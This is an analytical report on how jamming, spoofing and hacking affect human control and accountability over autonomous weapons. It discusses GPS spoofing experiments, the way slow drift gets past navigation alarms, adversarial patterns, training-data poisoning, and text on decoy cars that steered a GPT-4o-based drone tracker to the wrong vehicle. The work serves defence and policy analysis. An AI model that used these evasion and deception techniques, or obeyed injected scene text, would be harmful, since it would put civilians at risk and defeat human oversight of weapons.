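# Jamming, spoofing and hacking of autonomous weapons: whether human control and accountability survive

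## Autonomous weapons, human control and what both depend on

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are decades old. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships from missiles since 1980. An operator normally controls it but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than one person can track. Newer designs travel much further from the people who launch them, and they look for targets with cameras and trained software.

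Armies want autonomous weapons partly because of jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable. A remotely piloted drone is of little use without its pilot's signal. Horowitz, whose former office in the Pentagon rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the war between Russia and Ukraine has shown that AI-enabled weapons are necessary for this reason. Governments promise that people will direct autonomous weapons, stop them when necessary and answer for what they do, but the jamming that makes autonomy attractive also cuts those people off from the weapon. An enemy can also use spoofing (feeding a receiver or sensor false input that it accepts as real) or compromise (gaining unauthorised influence over a weapon's software, hardware, data or command system).

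### Which weapons count as autonomous

The United States issued the world's first government policy on autonomous weapons in a 2012 directive. Its reissue, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group for engagement, and engaging it means using force against it.

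A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still perform tasks such as tracking the target, timing the shot and homing in by itself, as long as the operator chose the target or group. Under the glossary's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon that a crew sends after that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while an identical weapon sent after any tank of that model is autonomous.

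Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, although the seeker might home in on a neighbouring ship as readily as the chosen one. The directive relies on the crew's tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. This works as long as the missile is where the crew believes it to be. If it is ten kilometres off course when the seeker switches on, the missile is in effect selecting its own target.

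An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can watch and stop before unacceptable damage occurs. The US definition expressly includes stopping it after a failure, and the glossary lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. The category therefore presupposes a stop function that works under attack, which engineers may or may not be able to build.

Governments do not agree on these boundaries. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found states still divided on definitions after more than a decade of talks. The main forum is an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group did adopt a characterization by consensus on 4 September 2026, and *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, analyses it phrase by phrase. The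 characterization covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without a human operator intervening.

The UN wording classifies a system by its capability. At a United Nations session shortly before the adoption, the group's chair explained that neither the purpose behind a system's design nor its primary function makes any difference. The US distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons instead rests on intended use, so a homing missile could be semi-autonomous under the US glossary and, arguably, autonomous under the UN wording. The two texts treat target groups similarly. The chair also distinguished between a formation that planners have selected and a class of objects from which the system selects.

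The main concern in EJIL: Talk! is networks. One sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may check the sighting, and a launcher in a third place may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to say in advance which machines belong to the weapon. A hacker who breaks into a distant sensor may therefore already have access to part of the weapon.

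Loose terms have had consequences outside Geneva too. According to *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, the 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about the difference between "fully autonomous weapons" and "autonomous weapon systems". The article favors asking how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. A settlement is not near. The treaty's review conference agreed to further talks in November 2026, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The US glossary is at least convenient to work with, because it marks where each category ends.

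### One drone, from launch to inquiry

In a hypothetical case, an army brigade wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars that move every few hours. Its staff know only that the radars are somewhere in a 10-by-15-kilometre area of farmland. The brigade has a propeller-driven strike drone with a warhead in the nose and a camera underneath. The commander authorises the drone to search the area for forty minutes and attack one vehicle of the radar's type. An operator at a ground station watches the video and can call the drone back until the last few seconds.

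This weapon is autonomous because its target is a type of radar, not a specific target group. It is also operator-supervised, because the operator can stop it. If the staff had found three radars parked in an orchard and sent the same drone after only those three, the mission would have been semi-autonomous.

The commander's order establishes a good deal of human control before the drone takes off. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) count limits on target type, area and duration as control measures, alongside steps to keep civilians out of the area and arrangements that let a person supervise and intervene. In their view, the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Limits reduce that uncertainty, but once the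 drone is in the air, a machine has to apply them and depends on its inputs to do so.

At launch, the weapon must have the map of the search area, the description of the radar and the permission to attack that the commander approved. The software that reads them must be the same software that the testers examined.

On the way, the drone needs its position, which it usually takes from navigation satellites and checks against its own motion sensors. It uses this position both to reach the farmland and to apply the commander's limit on area, so a false position shifts the limit along with the aircraft.

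Over the farmland, the weapon needs sensor data, in this case camera images, and recognition software that compares shapes in the images with the shape of the radar vehicle. A real radar under a net or a plywood copy in the open can mislead it.

Before attacking, the software checks whether the drone is inside the area, whether the forty minutes have run out, whether the match is close enough and whether a stop command has arrived. The last check is weak because the absence of a stop command can mean either that the operator accepts the attack or that jamming has blocked the command.

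Recalling a drone requires a working two-way control link, the communications channel between the weapon and the people directing it. The operator needs video and status reports from the drone to see a reason to stop, and the recall command must reach the drone. The command must also be authenticated, meaning that the drone can check cryptographically that it is genuine and unaltered. Otherwise, the enemy could also send the drone home. The onboard software must then carry out the command.

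Suppose the drone hits a grain lorry. An inquiry would need the order, the software version, the operator's commands, the video, and the drone's own log of what it recognised and how close the match was. The explosion has probably destroyed any log on board, leaving only the data the drone sent to the ground over the link. Investigators may therefore have no record from the drone of the minutes when jamming prevented the operator from seeing what it was doing.

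HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, points out that the internal components of autonomous weapons and the external networks they depend on are linked, so an error in one may spread to others. If the drone's satellite position is wrong by twenty kilometres, the drone will search the wrong farmland even if its camera, recognition software and link all work perfectly. The operator's map will still show it over the right farmland, because the map uses the position the drone reports.

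### When control survives, and when accountability does

Human control survives an attack if an authorised person can still learn what is happening, decide what to do, and have the decision take effect in time. The operator with the false map has a live link and a working stop button, but cannot learn what is happening and so is not in control in any useful sense. An operator who sees the lorry clearly but cannot get a command through can make a decision, but it has no effect. If an intruder is sending the commands, the drone is under the control of a human who is not authorised.

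The words "in time" come down to simple arithmetic. Say that the drone recognises a vehicle at 1,500 metres and flies at 50 metres a second, which leaves 30 seconds. Control then requires that

time to learn + time to decide + time to take effect < 30 seconds.

If the video takes 3 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 15 to look and judge, and sending the command and turning the weapon away take another 2, the process takes 20 seconds in total, with 10 to spare. Interference that delays the video by another 12 seconds would make the operator too late to turn the weapon away, even though the link stays up.

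Some weapons leave no such interval. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that switches on its seeker after launch, finds a target with a computer vision algorithm and attacks it. No one can overrule the missile after launch, so launch is the last moment when a person can exercise control as the test defines it. After that, only the preset limits restrain the missile, and they are only as reliable as its position data, clock and software.

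Accountability requires a reliable record of what happened, a person or state to whom others can assign the act, and a body able to impose consequences, such as a court martial or a criminal court. One principle that the UN expert group affirmed in 2019, quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, is that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This means the weapon cannot be held accountable, but it does not identify the person who should be. The group's later draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is more practical and would require states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may have broken the law of war.

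Accountability can survive even when human control fails. Suppose jamming begins just after the operator has recognised the lorry for what it is, and the stop command never arrives, so nobody can prevent the strike. The ground station has still kept the order and the video up to that moment, the commander had read a warning of heavy jamming in the area, and a court martial can ask why the launch went ahead.

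Accountability can also fail when human control survives. Suppose that this time the link works perfectly, and the operator sees the lorry, has time to stop the attack and lets it continue. That night an intruder wipes the ground station's logs. Because four operators had been sharing one login, investigators cannot establish which of them was at the screen.

At a United Nations session in September 2026, one delegation defended the concept of human control, arguing that it is needed to determine who is legally responsible. The two cases suggest that accountability depends less on control than this argument implies. Control does help, because a person who could have stopped an attack is an obvious one to question. But good records can preserve accountability after control is lost, and an operator can have full control without leaving any record of what they did.

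### What the two policy phrases leave open

Two phrases dominate the policy debate about human control. "Meaningful human control", the wording of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, means that a person should understand and influence the use of force well enough that the decision is truly a human one. "Appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Department of Defense directive, means that people must make an informed decision before a weapon uses force. How much they supervise the weapon after that decision depends on the weapon and the situation.

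The US government has consistently opposed the campaign's phrase. Horowitz explains its objection, which is that the phrase implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. The objection is fair, since nobody can call back a bomb either, but it is incomplete. A crew that bombs a bridge has chosen the bridge, while the drone's commander has chosen a type of vehicle and an area of countryside. The expert group's draft of December 2025 combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the last week of the talks, Human Rights Watch was still urging states to attach the word "human" to both nouns (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

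None of this wording settles what should happen when an enemy interferes. If jamming begins in the drone's twenty-fifth minute over the farmland, one supporter of meaningful human control could hold that control has ended and the drone must not attack. Another could reply that the commander's limits on area, time and target are a form of control and are still in force. The US phrase doesn't settle the question either, because the commander made an informed decision, but about a drone with an operator watching. If the enemy has also spoofed the drone's position, the drone is searching for targets somewhere other than the place where the commander weighed the danger to civilians.

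The detailed rules address interference somewhat better than the general phrases about human control do. Besides setting duties on security and testing, the US directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to break off or get further input from the operator. The operator cannot answer when the link is jammed, and the directive sets no limit on how long the weapon may wait. A drone that has been fed a false position may have no sign that it has left the area. The GGE on LAWS draft asks that users be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon contain a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. Read literally, this wording would allow a timer alone to meet the requirement, with no person involved.

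Governments have since given different interpretations. Türkiye said at the United Nations session of 4 September that references to control should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, Russia wanted each state to decide on its own forms and methods of control, while Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. None of the three addressed what should happen when a drone has recognised a target but has no working communications link and only thirty seconds left.

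## Jamming, spoofing and compromise: how they differ

A drone that loses contact thirty seconds before an attack may have been jammed, spoofed or compromised. If it was jammed, noise is blocking its radio, but its software and position data are still sound and the commander's limits still apply as intended. If it was spoofed, false signals have misled it about its position, so its software, though intact, applies those limits in the wrong place. If it was compromised, an intruder has gained access to its software, and neither its behaviour nor its reports are strong evidence of its condition. Each case calls for a different response, but they can look the same from the ground station.

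### What each attack damages

Jamming disrupts a signal's availability, and the receiver can usually detect the loss. For example, the video freezes or the navigation display shows no position. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), small drones that lose the control link hover, fly home or make a forced landing, depending on the autopilot's settings. They can do this by detecting only that the signal is gone, without any information about the enemy.

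A reactive jammer transmits only when it picks up traffic on the link, and Sharifi and colleagues class it as harder to detect than continuous noise. The operator may see only dropped frames and late replies, and assume the terrain is causing them.

People can also overlook a loss of signal that the equipment has registered. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, describe the cruise liner Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995. Soon after departure, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose, and the navigation unit switched to estimating the ship's position from compass and speed. The crew did not notice the change, and the ship was 31 kilometres off its track when it ran aground near Nantucket. Manufacturers then made the loss of satellite signals more noticeable on the bridge, and a second receiver became standard. Neither change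 helps against spoofing, because no signal goes missing and both receivers pick up the same false one.

Spoofing feeds false data to software that is still working as its designers intended. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of failures in computer-controlled machinery, notes that satellite spoofing misleads a navigation system without changing its code. An inspector who later compared the drone's software with the approved version would find them identical. The operator may also see nothing wrong during the flight, with only the false map to go by.

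Compromise damages the integrity of the system itself. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker may rewrite the firmware (the software built into a device), alter an update, or tamper with a component before the buyer receives it. Compromise can be harder to detect than spoofing because the software that flies the drone also produces its status messages. An intruder who controls that software can make the drone report the approved route and a healthy link, regardless of its actual route or link status. The intruder may also be able to switch off the checks that would detect a false position.

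A compromise can be partial, and it can sit idle for months. In 2011 a virus infected the systems at a US air base from which crews flew Predator and Reaper drones. According to Shrestha and colleagues, it recorded the pilots' keystrokes and survived repeated attempts to remove it. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard warns of hostile code that lies dormant in a weapon until something triggers it. A software flaw may also be present in every weapon of the same class, whereas a jammer affects only the receivers within its range. Vignard thinks such flaws might go unnoticed for longer in autonomous weapons, because the operators are further away and interact with them less.

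### Hard cases

A plywood copy of a radar counts as spoofing, although it involves no electronics. The drone's camera captures the copy accurately, but the recognition software mislabels it as a radar. Nothing has interfered with the drone's positioning, communications link or code.

Replaying a genuine signal is also spoofing. An attacker can pick up real satellite signals and rebroadcast them at higher power, a technique called meaconing. The content is authentic, but it arrives late and by way of the attacker's antenna, so the receiver computes a wrong position. The trade magazine GPS World notes that the reported position is likely to jump when the receiver switches to the rebroadcast signal, which may alert the user. An enemy can also replay commands. A recall order recorded on Monday still has a valid cryptographic signature on Tuesday, so the drone has to check that an order is fresh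 as well as genuine.

A tampered component can produce the same symptoms as spoofing. If someone has altered a drone's satellite receiver to report false positions, the flight computer gets the same kind of input that a spoofer would supply, but the cause is a compromise. The difference matters because a drone can escape spoofing by flying out of the spoofer's range, while an altered receiver can keep reporting false positions wherever the drone goes.

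Researchers do not always define these terms the same way. Sharifi and colleagues call jammers "deceptive" when they send messages that imitate the link's own traffic. Judged by its effect, this is spoofing, because the receiver gets usable but false messages.

Jamming can also be the first step of a spoofing attack. Noise on the satellite frequencies makes a receiver lose the real signals, and when it searches for them again, it may lock on to a stronger false one. The operator would see the position disappear and return, and could easily assume the problem was over. An attacker can also jam a well-protected signal so that the weapon falls back on a poorly protected one.

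### How a receiver can check its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. With four satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A spoofer sends signals timed to match a different location. Texas researchers spoofed a drone this way in 2012. They later explained in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* that civil GPS, the American system, could be spoofed because its signals were open to everyone and had no authentication.

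Inertial sensors provide an independent check. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure turns, so a computer that knows the drone's starting point can keep estimating its position without any radio signal. An enemy can still attack these sensors with sound. Bulusu describes an attack in which a single tone made a gyroscope resonate and report false rotation, which destabilised the drone. A radio transmitter cannot carry out this attack.

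The bigger weakness is that small measurement errors add up, and the inertial estimate wanders. Navigation computers therefore combine the two sources. Once a second, say, the computer predicts the drone's position from its previous estimate and the inertial sensors. It compares the prediction with the satellite position, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the satellite position. The comparison doubles as a test for spoofing:

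gap = satellite position − predicted position,

with an alarm if the gap, in either direction, exceeds a set limit.

### Where to set the alarm

The limit has to leave room for ordinary error. Suppose that, when there is no attack, the gap follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and that each second's check is independent. An alarm set at 30 metres, or three standard deviations, would then sound by chance on 0.27 per cent of checks, or about once every six minutes. The operator would get six or seven false alarms during the drone's forty-minute search and would probably start ignoring them.

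Raising the limit to 50 metres, or five standard deviations, cuts the chance of a false alarm to about one in 1.7 million checks, or one in about 20 days of continuous flight. But it also lets larger errors through. If a spoofer suddenly shifts the satellite position by 40 metres, the tighter alarm has about a five in six chance of sounding at the next check, and the looser one has about a one in six chance.

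Engineers often choose the false-alarm rate first and derive the limit from it. Bhatti and Humphreys, for instance, allowed one false alarm a month in their calculations for ships. A weapon's designer has a harder choice, because a false alarm may make the weapon abandon an attack on a real radar, while a missed detection may leave it searching the wrong village.

### Why a slow error gets through

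Either alarm would catch a sudden jump of several hundred metres at once. A slow error may escape both, because every correction moves the drone's own estimate towards the false position. Suppose the computer closes a fifth of the gap each second, while the false position drifts away from the true one at 1 metre a second. The gap grows until the correction cancels the drift:

gap = drift per second ÷ fraction corrected = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 metres.

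After ten minutes, the satellite position is 600 metres wrong, but the gap is only 5 metres, plus the usual noise. The 50-metre alarm would sound about once every three days. The 30-metre alarm would sound roughly every two and a half minutes instead of every six. An operator who counted the alarms might become suspicious, but each one would look like a false alarm.

Better inertial sensors help because the computer can correct them more gently. If it closes only a fiftieth of the gap each second, the same drift pushes the gap towards 50 metres and should trip the tighter alarm within about a minute. To keep the gap at 5 metres, the spoofer would have to slow the drift to 10 centimetres a second, which adds up to only 60 metres in ten minutes. Good sensors therefore limit how far a slow deception can go in a short flight, though they don't rule it out.

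In June 2013 Bhatti and Humphreys spoofed the satellite navigation of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean with the crew's cooperation. The captain kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned track, and each correction took the real ship further off it. The researchers later ran the recorded data through a detector that compared the satellite positions with the ship's compass heading and assumed speed. When the false drift was slow enough to pass for an ocean current, the detector missed it until the ship was more than 200 metres off track. When they made the drift four times faster, the detector caught it in four of five runs, which differed only in when the checks began.

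They also looked for the best interval between checks. If checks are too frequent, too little error builds up between them to reveal an attack, and if they are too rare, the attacker can finish between checks. Even at the best interval, a ship that must stay within 400 metres of its track would probably miss the worst attack, while one with seven kilometres to spare would almost always catch it in time. The brigade's search area is many kilometres across, so an error of a few hundred metres may be harmless in the middle but disastrous at an edge near houses.

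Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017), in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, are more optimistic. Their monitor adds up the squared gaps over time instead of judging each one separately, so a small but persistent error counts for more. They note that the false signal also has to reproduce the aircraft's movements as gusts push it about and its autopilot reacts to the false positions, because the inertial sensors register these movements. In simulations of a Boeing 747 coming in to land, the monitor detected spoofing easily unless the spoofer could track the aircraft with near-perfect accuracy and no delay, which the team considers unrealistic.

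Newer simulations of a small drone gave a much worse result. In Panda (2026), *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, a drone with trained navigation software flew to a goal through moving air traffic. Panda then searched for false positions that would most harm the mission while staying within the range of ordinary error. These false positions cut the success rate from about 98 per cent to between 28 and 29 per cent and raised the median collision rate from 2 per cent to at least 70 per cent. One detector performed barely better than chance. Another raised the alarm in only 10 to 15 per cent of flights, although it had caught nearly all the cruder attacks.

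These figures are probably close to a worst case. The simulation adds the false offset directly to the satellite measurement, which amounts to assuming that the attacker always knows exactly where the drone is. Tanıl and colleagues thought that unrealistic. Small errors are also more dangerous in traffic than over empty fields. Still, Panda's result is a reason not to treat a passed consistency check as proof that the flight is safe. The check measures how unusual a position is, and an error that looks ordinary can still steer the drone into an obstacle.

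### The Texas drone experiments

In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin took over a flying drone using false GPS signals. The university's announcement, *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, called it the first known unequivocal demonstration that this was technically feasible.

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test, which took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an unmodified rotorcraft about 1.5 metres long, of a kind police forces used. It combined civil GPS with inertial sensors, a magnetometer and an altimeter. An operator told it to hover about 18 metres above the ground, and the team transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

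The false signals captured the receiver immediately. The team then made the reported position drift, and the autopilot compensated by flying the drone in the opposite direction. In the most dramatic runs, the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, and it dropped towards the ground. The drone measured its height only with the altimeter, but its software also used GPS vertical speed to predict the height, so the false speed still affected the estimate. Adding a separate sensor therefore does not necessarily keep spoofed data out of a drone's estimates.

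In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) worked out the theory of capturing a drone by spoofing. They defined a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's estimates of its own position and velocity. Spoofing is covert if the attacker tries to escape detection by the receiver and by the software that compares it with other sensors, and overt otherwise. The team tested receivers to see how covertly a spoofer could capture a moving target, and simulated what the spoofer could do afterwards. Their field test achieved capture and "rudimentary control" before navigation errors caused the drone to crash.

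The experiments proved that capture was possible, but precise control was harder. Shepard and colleagues say that the spoofer's operator needs to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, because the false signals have broken the autopilot's own feedback. They found it easy to make a drone crash and hard to steer it finely. Their test was also a favourable case, because the drone was their own, was hovering and used civil signals. Some years later, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues reported in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* that little was still known about how drones behave under spoofing in the real world, and described the difficulties of taking one over completely without crashing it. But an enemy may not need a complete takeover, because diversion was enough to bring strike drones into the Baltic states in 2026.

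### The American drone that came down in Iran

The most famous alleged case of drone spoofing remains unproven. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone that had been on a CIA surveillance mission. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. They then fed it false GPS positions, he said, so that it landed in Iran while its computer registered that it was at its home base in Afghanistan. He said the drone's underside was damaged because the landing site and the base differed in altitude by a few metres.

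US officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, later said the service knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it, but SecurityWeek reported that the Air Force would not release details.

Independent experts interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* were mostly sceptical too. They saw at least three obstacles: Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft, jam its encrypted GPS signal at high altitude, and substitute a signal that the drone would obey. Most thought it more likely that the drone had malfunctioned and glided to a rough landing. The damage to its underside fits that explanation and the engineer's equally well. However, a leaked US Air Force report had described ways to spoof even encrypted military GPS, and one analyst thought Iran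 could have captured the drone with Russian or Chinese help.

Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" but relay a conjecture about how the capture might have worked. If the drone was programmed to use civil GPS whenever it lost the military signals, an enemy could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones. Nobody has shown publicly that the drone had such a fallback. Some later writers still treat the Iranian account as settled, and Shrestha and colleagues list the capture as a known spoofing attack. The public evidence is too weak to settle the question, because it consists of one anonymous engineer's story and denials by a government that kept its own findings secret.

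The story does illustrate a real design problem. Having a drone fly home when it loses its control link is a sensible safety rule, but it means an enemy can choose when the drone must depend on its navigation, by jamming the link.

### Defences for navigation

Encrypted military signals are the most direct protection against forgery. Bhatti and Humphreys explain that the waveforms of these signals are designed to be unpredictable, whereas the structure of civil signals is public. Encryption does not stop jamming with noise, and it does not by itself stop an enemy from rebroadcasting a genuine signal. Its value also depends on what the weapon does when it loses the encrypted signal. A drone that switches to civil GPS is exposed to forgery again. If it does not use the civil signal, it has no satellite position, but it can detect and report the loss.

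Directional antennas help because genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a jammer or spoofer on the ground usually transmits from one place. An array of antennas can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of the interference. Even two antennas can help expose a spoofer, since signals that should come from different satellites will all arrive from the same direction. Bhatti and Humphreys thought the two-antenna method especially promising for ships, where size and cost matter less than on a small drone.

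About a decade later, Sharifi and colleagues still judged antenna arrays too bulky, heavy and power-intensive for small drones. For radio links they favoured lighter methods, such as hopping rapidly between frequencies in a sequence that both ends share, although a jammer that adapts to the hopping can get round it. The cheap drones that armies buy in large numbers are therefore likely to have the weakest protection.

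Visual navigation doesn't need satellite signals. A camera and inertial sensors can track how far the drone has moved, but the error grows with distance, so the drone also needs to match its surroundings to a map from time to time. The system in *NGPS* (2026) compares pictures from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images, at heights of 60 to 150 metres or more. Matching is difficult because the pictures differ in scale and viewing angle, the scenery has changed since the satellite passed over, and computing power on board is limited. Using the drone's speed to predict where to look next reduced failed matches by 32 per cent at 4 metres a second, which is less than a tenth of the speed of the brigade's drone.

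Other teams match shapes instead of photographs. The system in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) measures the ground with a laser scanner and compares changes in height with stored terrain data. In a German competition where the organisers set the conditions, it was the only entry to manage kilometre-scale flights in adverse conditions, less than 25 metres above the ground. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) matches the outlines of buildings to maps of their footprints.

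These methods can also strengthen the consistency check. When satellite and inertial positions disagree, the computer may be unable to determine which is wrong, and the camera provides a third position to compare. A radio spoofer cannot alter the landscape, so checking the camera's view against the map should eventually reveal even a slow false drift. This should take longer over the brigade's farmland than over a town, because farmland has few corners and rooftops to match, and a field may look different if a farmer has ploughed it since the last satellite image.

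## False sensor pictures and the person who approves the target

A drone can be in the right place, with intact code and a working link, and still attack the wrong vehicle because its sensors or recognition software have produced a false picture. Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025), in *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, define an illusion as a picture that is plausible under a robot's own model of the world but does not match reality. The usual answer is to have a person approve each target. This can work only if the person has information that the deception has not affected.

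### Ways to deceive target recognition

The recognition software in the brigade's drone learned from thousands of labelled pictures. It gives each object in view a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the radar vehicle. Suppose the drone may attack anything that scores above 0.9. An enemy can try to keep a real radar vehicle's score below that limit, or push another object's score above it.

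The simplest method is a decoy, such as the plywood radar. The software scores it highly because it has the right shape, so its builder doesn't need to know anything about the software. The decoy may also deceive people.

An adversarial pattern exploits quirks of the software. Its designer works out which small colour changes would raise the score for a chosen wrong label, makes them, and repeats the process until the label changes. A pattern made for one photograph tends to fail when the camera moves. To overcome this, researchers at MIT in 2017 optimised a pattern over many simulated viewpoints at once and 3D-printed a turtle bearing it, which looked like an ordinary turtle to a person. Google's image classifier consistently labelled it a rifle, even when the researchers rotated or flipped it, as the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures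 in Warfare* (2024).

Kwik imagines an enemy handing out such turtles at a market so that an occupying army's sentry guns fire on the shoppers. He argues that handing them out would itself be an attack by the enemy. In the real experiment, the classifier only labelled single photographs, with no second sensor and no tracking of the object over time.

An attacker can send false returns to weapons that use radar or laser scanners. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distance by timing its own reflected pulses. An attacker who fires well-timed pulses back at it can make a vehicle appear where there is none, or hide a real one. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, describes both effects and notes that newer scanners resist them by varying the timing of their pulses. Radar has the same weakness. Engineers call the technique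 deception jamming, as in the survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), although it is a form of spoofing.

An attacker can corrupt a weapon's model before launch by poisoning its training data. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who add malicious examples to a training set so that the model learns a false association. Kwik gives the example of a tank whose software has learned to label friendly tanks as enemy tanks. This is compromise rather than spoofing because the fault is in the model. An attacker may also be able to interfere earlier, when the training data is generated. Developers can train robots on demonstrations from a world model, a program that generates video of what a robot might do. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes altering the images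 that go into a world model so that it generates dangerous demonstrations even from a safe request.

The newest method is to put written text in the scene. Some experimental drones and robots plan with a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written command and writes out what to do. The model can also read signs in the picture and may follow them as commands. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHAI* that simpler recognition software doesn't have this vulnerability. The brigade's drone only compares shapes, so it would not read a sign as a command.

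### Missing a target or attacking the wrong one

Hiding a target is different from supplying a false one, but evidence for the first is often mistaken for evidence for the second. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing that hides its wearer from drone cameras. In digital tests, the pattern defeated the detector it was optimised for 93 per cent of the time, and seven others between 40 and 96 per cent. They then printed it on a shirt and trousers, filmed the wearer from a drone and reported that it still worked well. Success in these tests means that the software failed to detect a person, which is no evidence that a weapon would attack someone else instead.

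Burbano and colleagues tested whether text on a decoy car could make a drone tracker choose the wrong vehicle. They gave CloudTrack, which looks for a vehicle matching a written description, the task of finding a missing police car. With GPT-4o as its language model, the tracker chose the decoy in 92 per cent of images, and in 91 per cent of new images not used to design the text. With a second model, the rate fell from 92.5 per cent to 66.5 per cent on new images, and that model chose the decoy about 15 per cent of the time without an attack.

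*Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026), a study of cheating in video games, measures hiding a player from an automatic aiming program separately from luring the program to a decoy. Hiding succeeds if no detection of the player scores above 0.4. Luring succeeds only if a decoy is the program's top detection and scores at least 0.4. Weapon testers need both figures, because a miss usually means the army loses a target, while a lure can cause an unintended engagement.

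Even a missed detection can kill the wrong people. If the drone is programmed to attack the best match in the area, hiding the real radar may leave a grain lorry as the best match. If the drone must break off when it detects a bus nearby, hiding the bus removes that protection.

### From a deceived sensor to a deceived weapon

Most experiments attack one component, but a weapon may combine several sensors, follow objects over time and run further checks before it acts. Combining sensor data, or fusion, should expose many deceptions. A plywood radar may look real on camera but return a weak radar echo, and a vehicle missing from the laser data may still appear on camera. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against fused sensors. The high success rates in this literature therefore apply more often to parts of a system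 than to whole systems.

Tracking also filters out brief errors. Suppose a pattern fools the camera in 60 per cent of frames, and the drone attacks only after ten matching frames in a row. If the frames were independent, the chance of the pattern fooling the camera in any given ten consecutive frames would be 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because the angle barely changes between frames, so a pattern that works in one is likely to work in the next.

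Tests on commercial products give some reason for caution about the laboratory results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that known attacks worked every time against some sign-recognition functions in some cars, but that overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems store the location of a sign once they detect it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must prevent even one detection. For the same reason, a false sign that appears only briefly might stay in memory.

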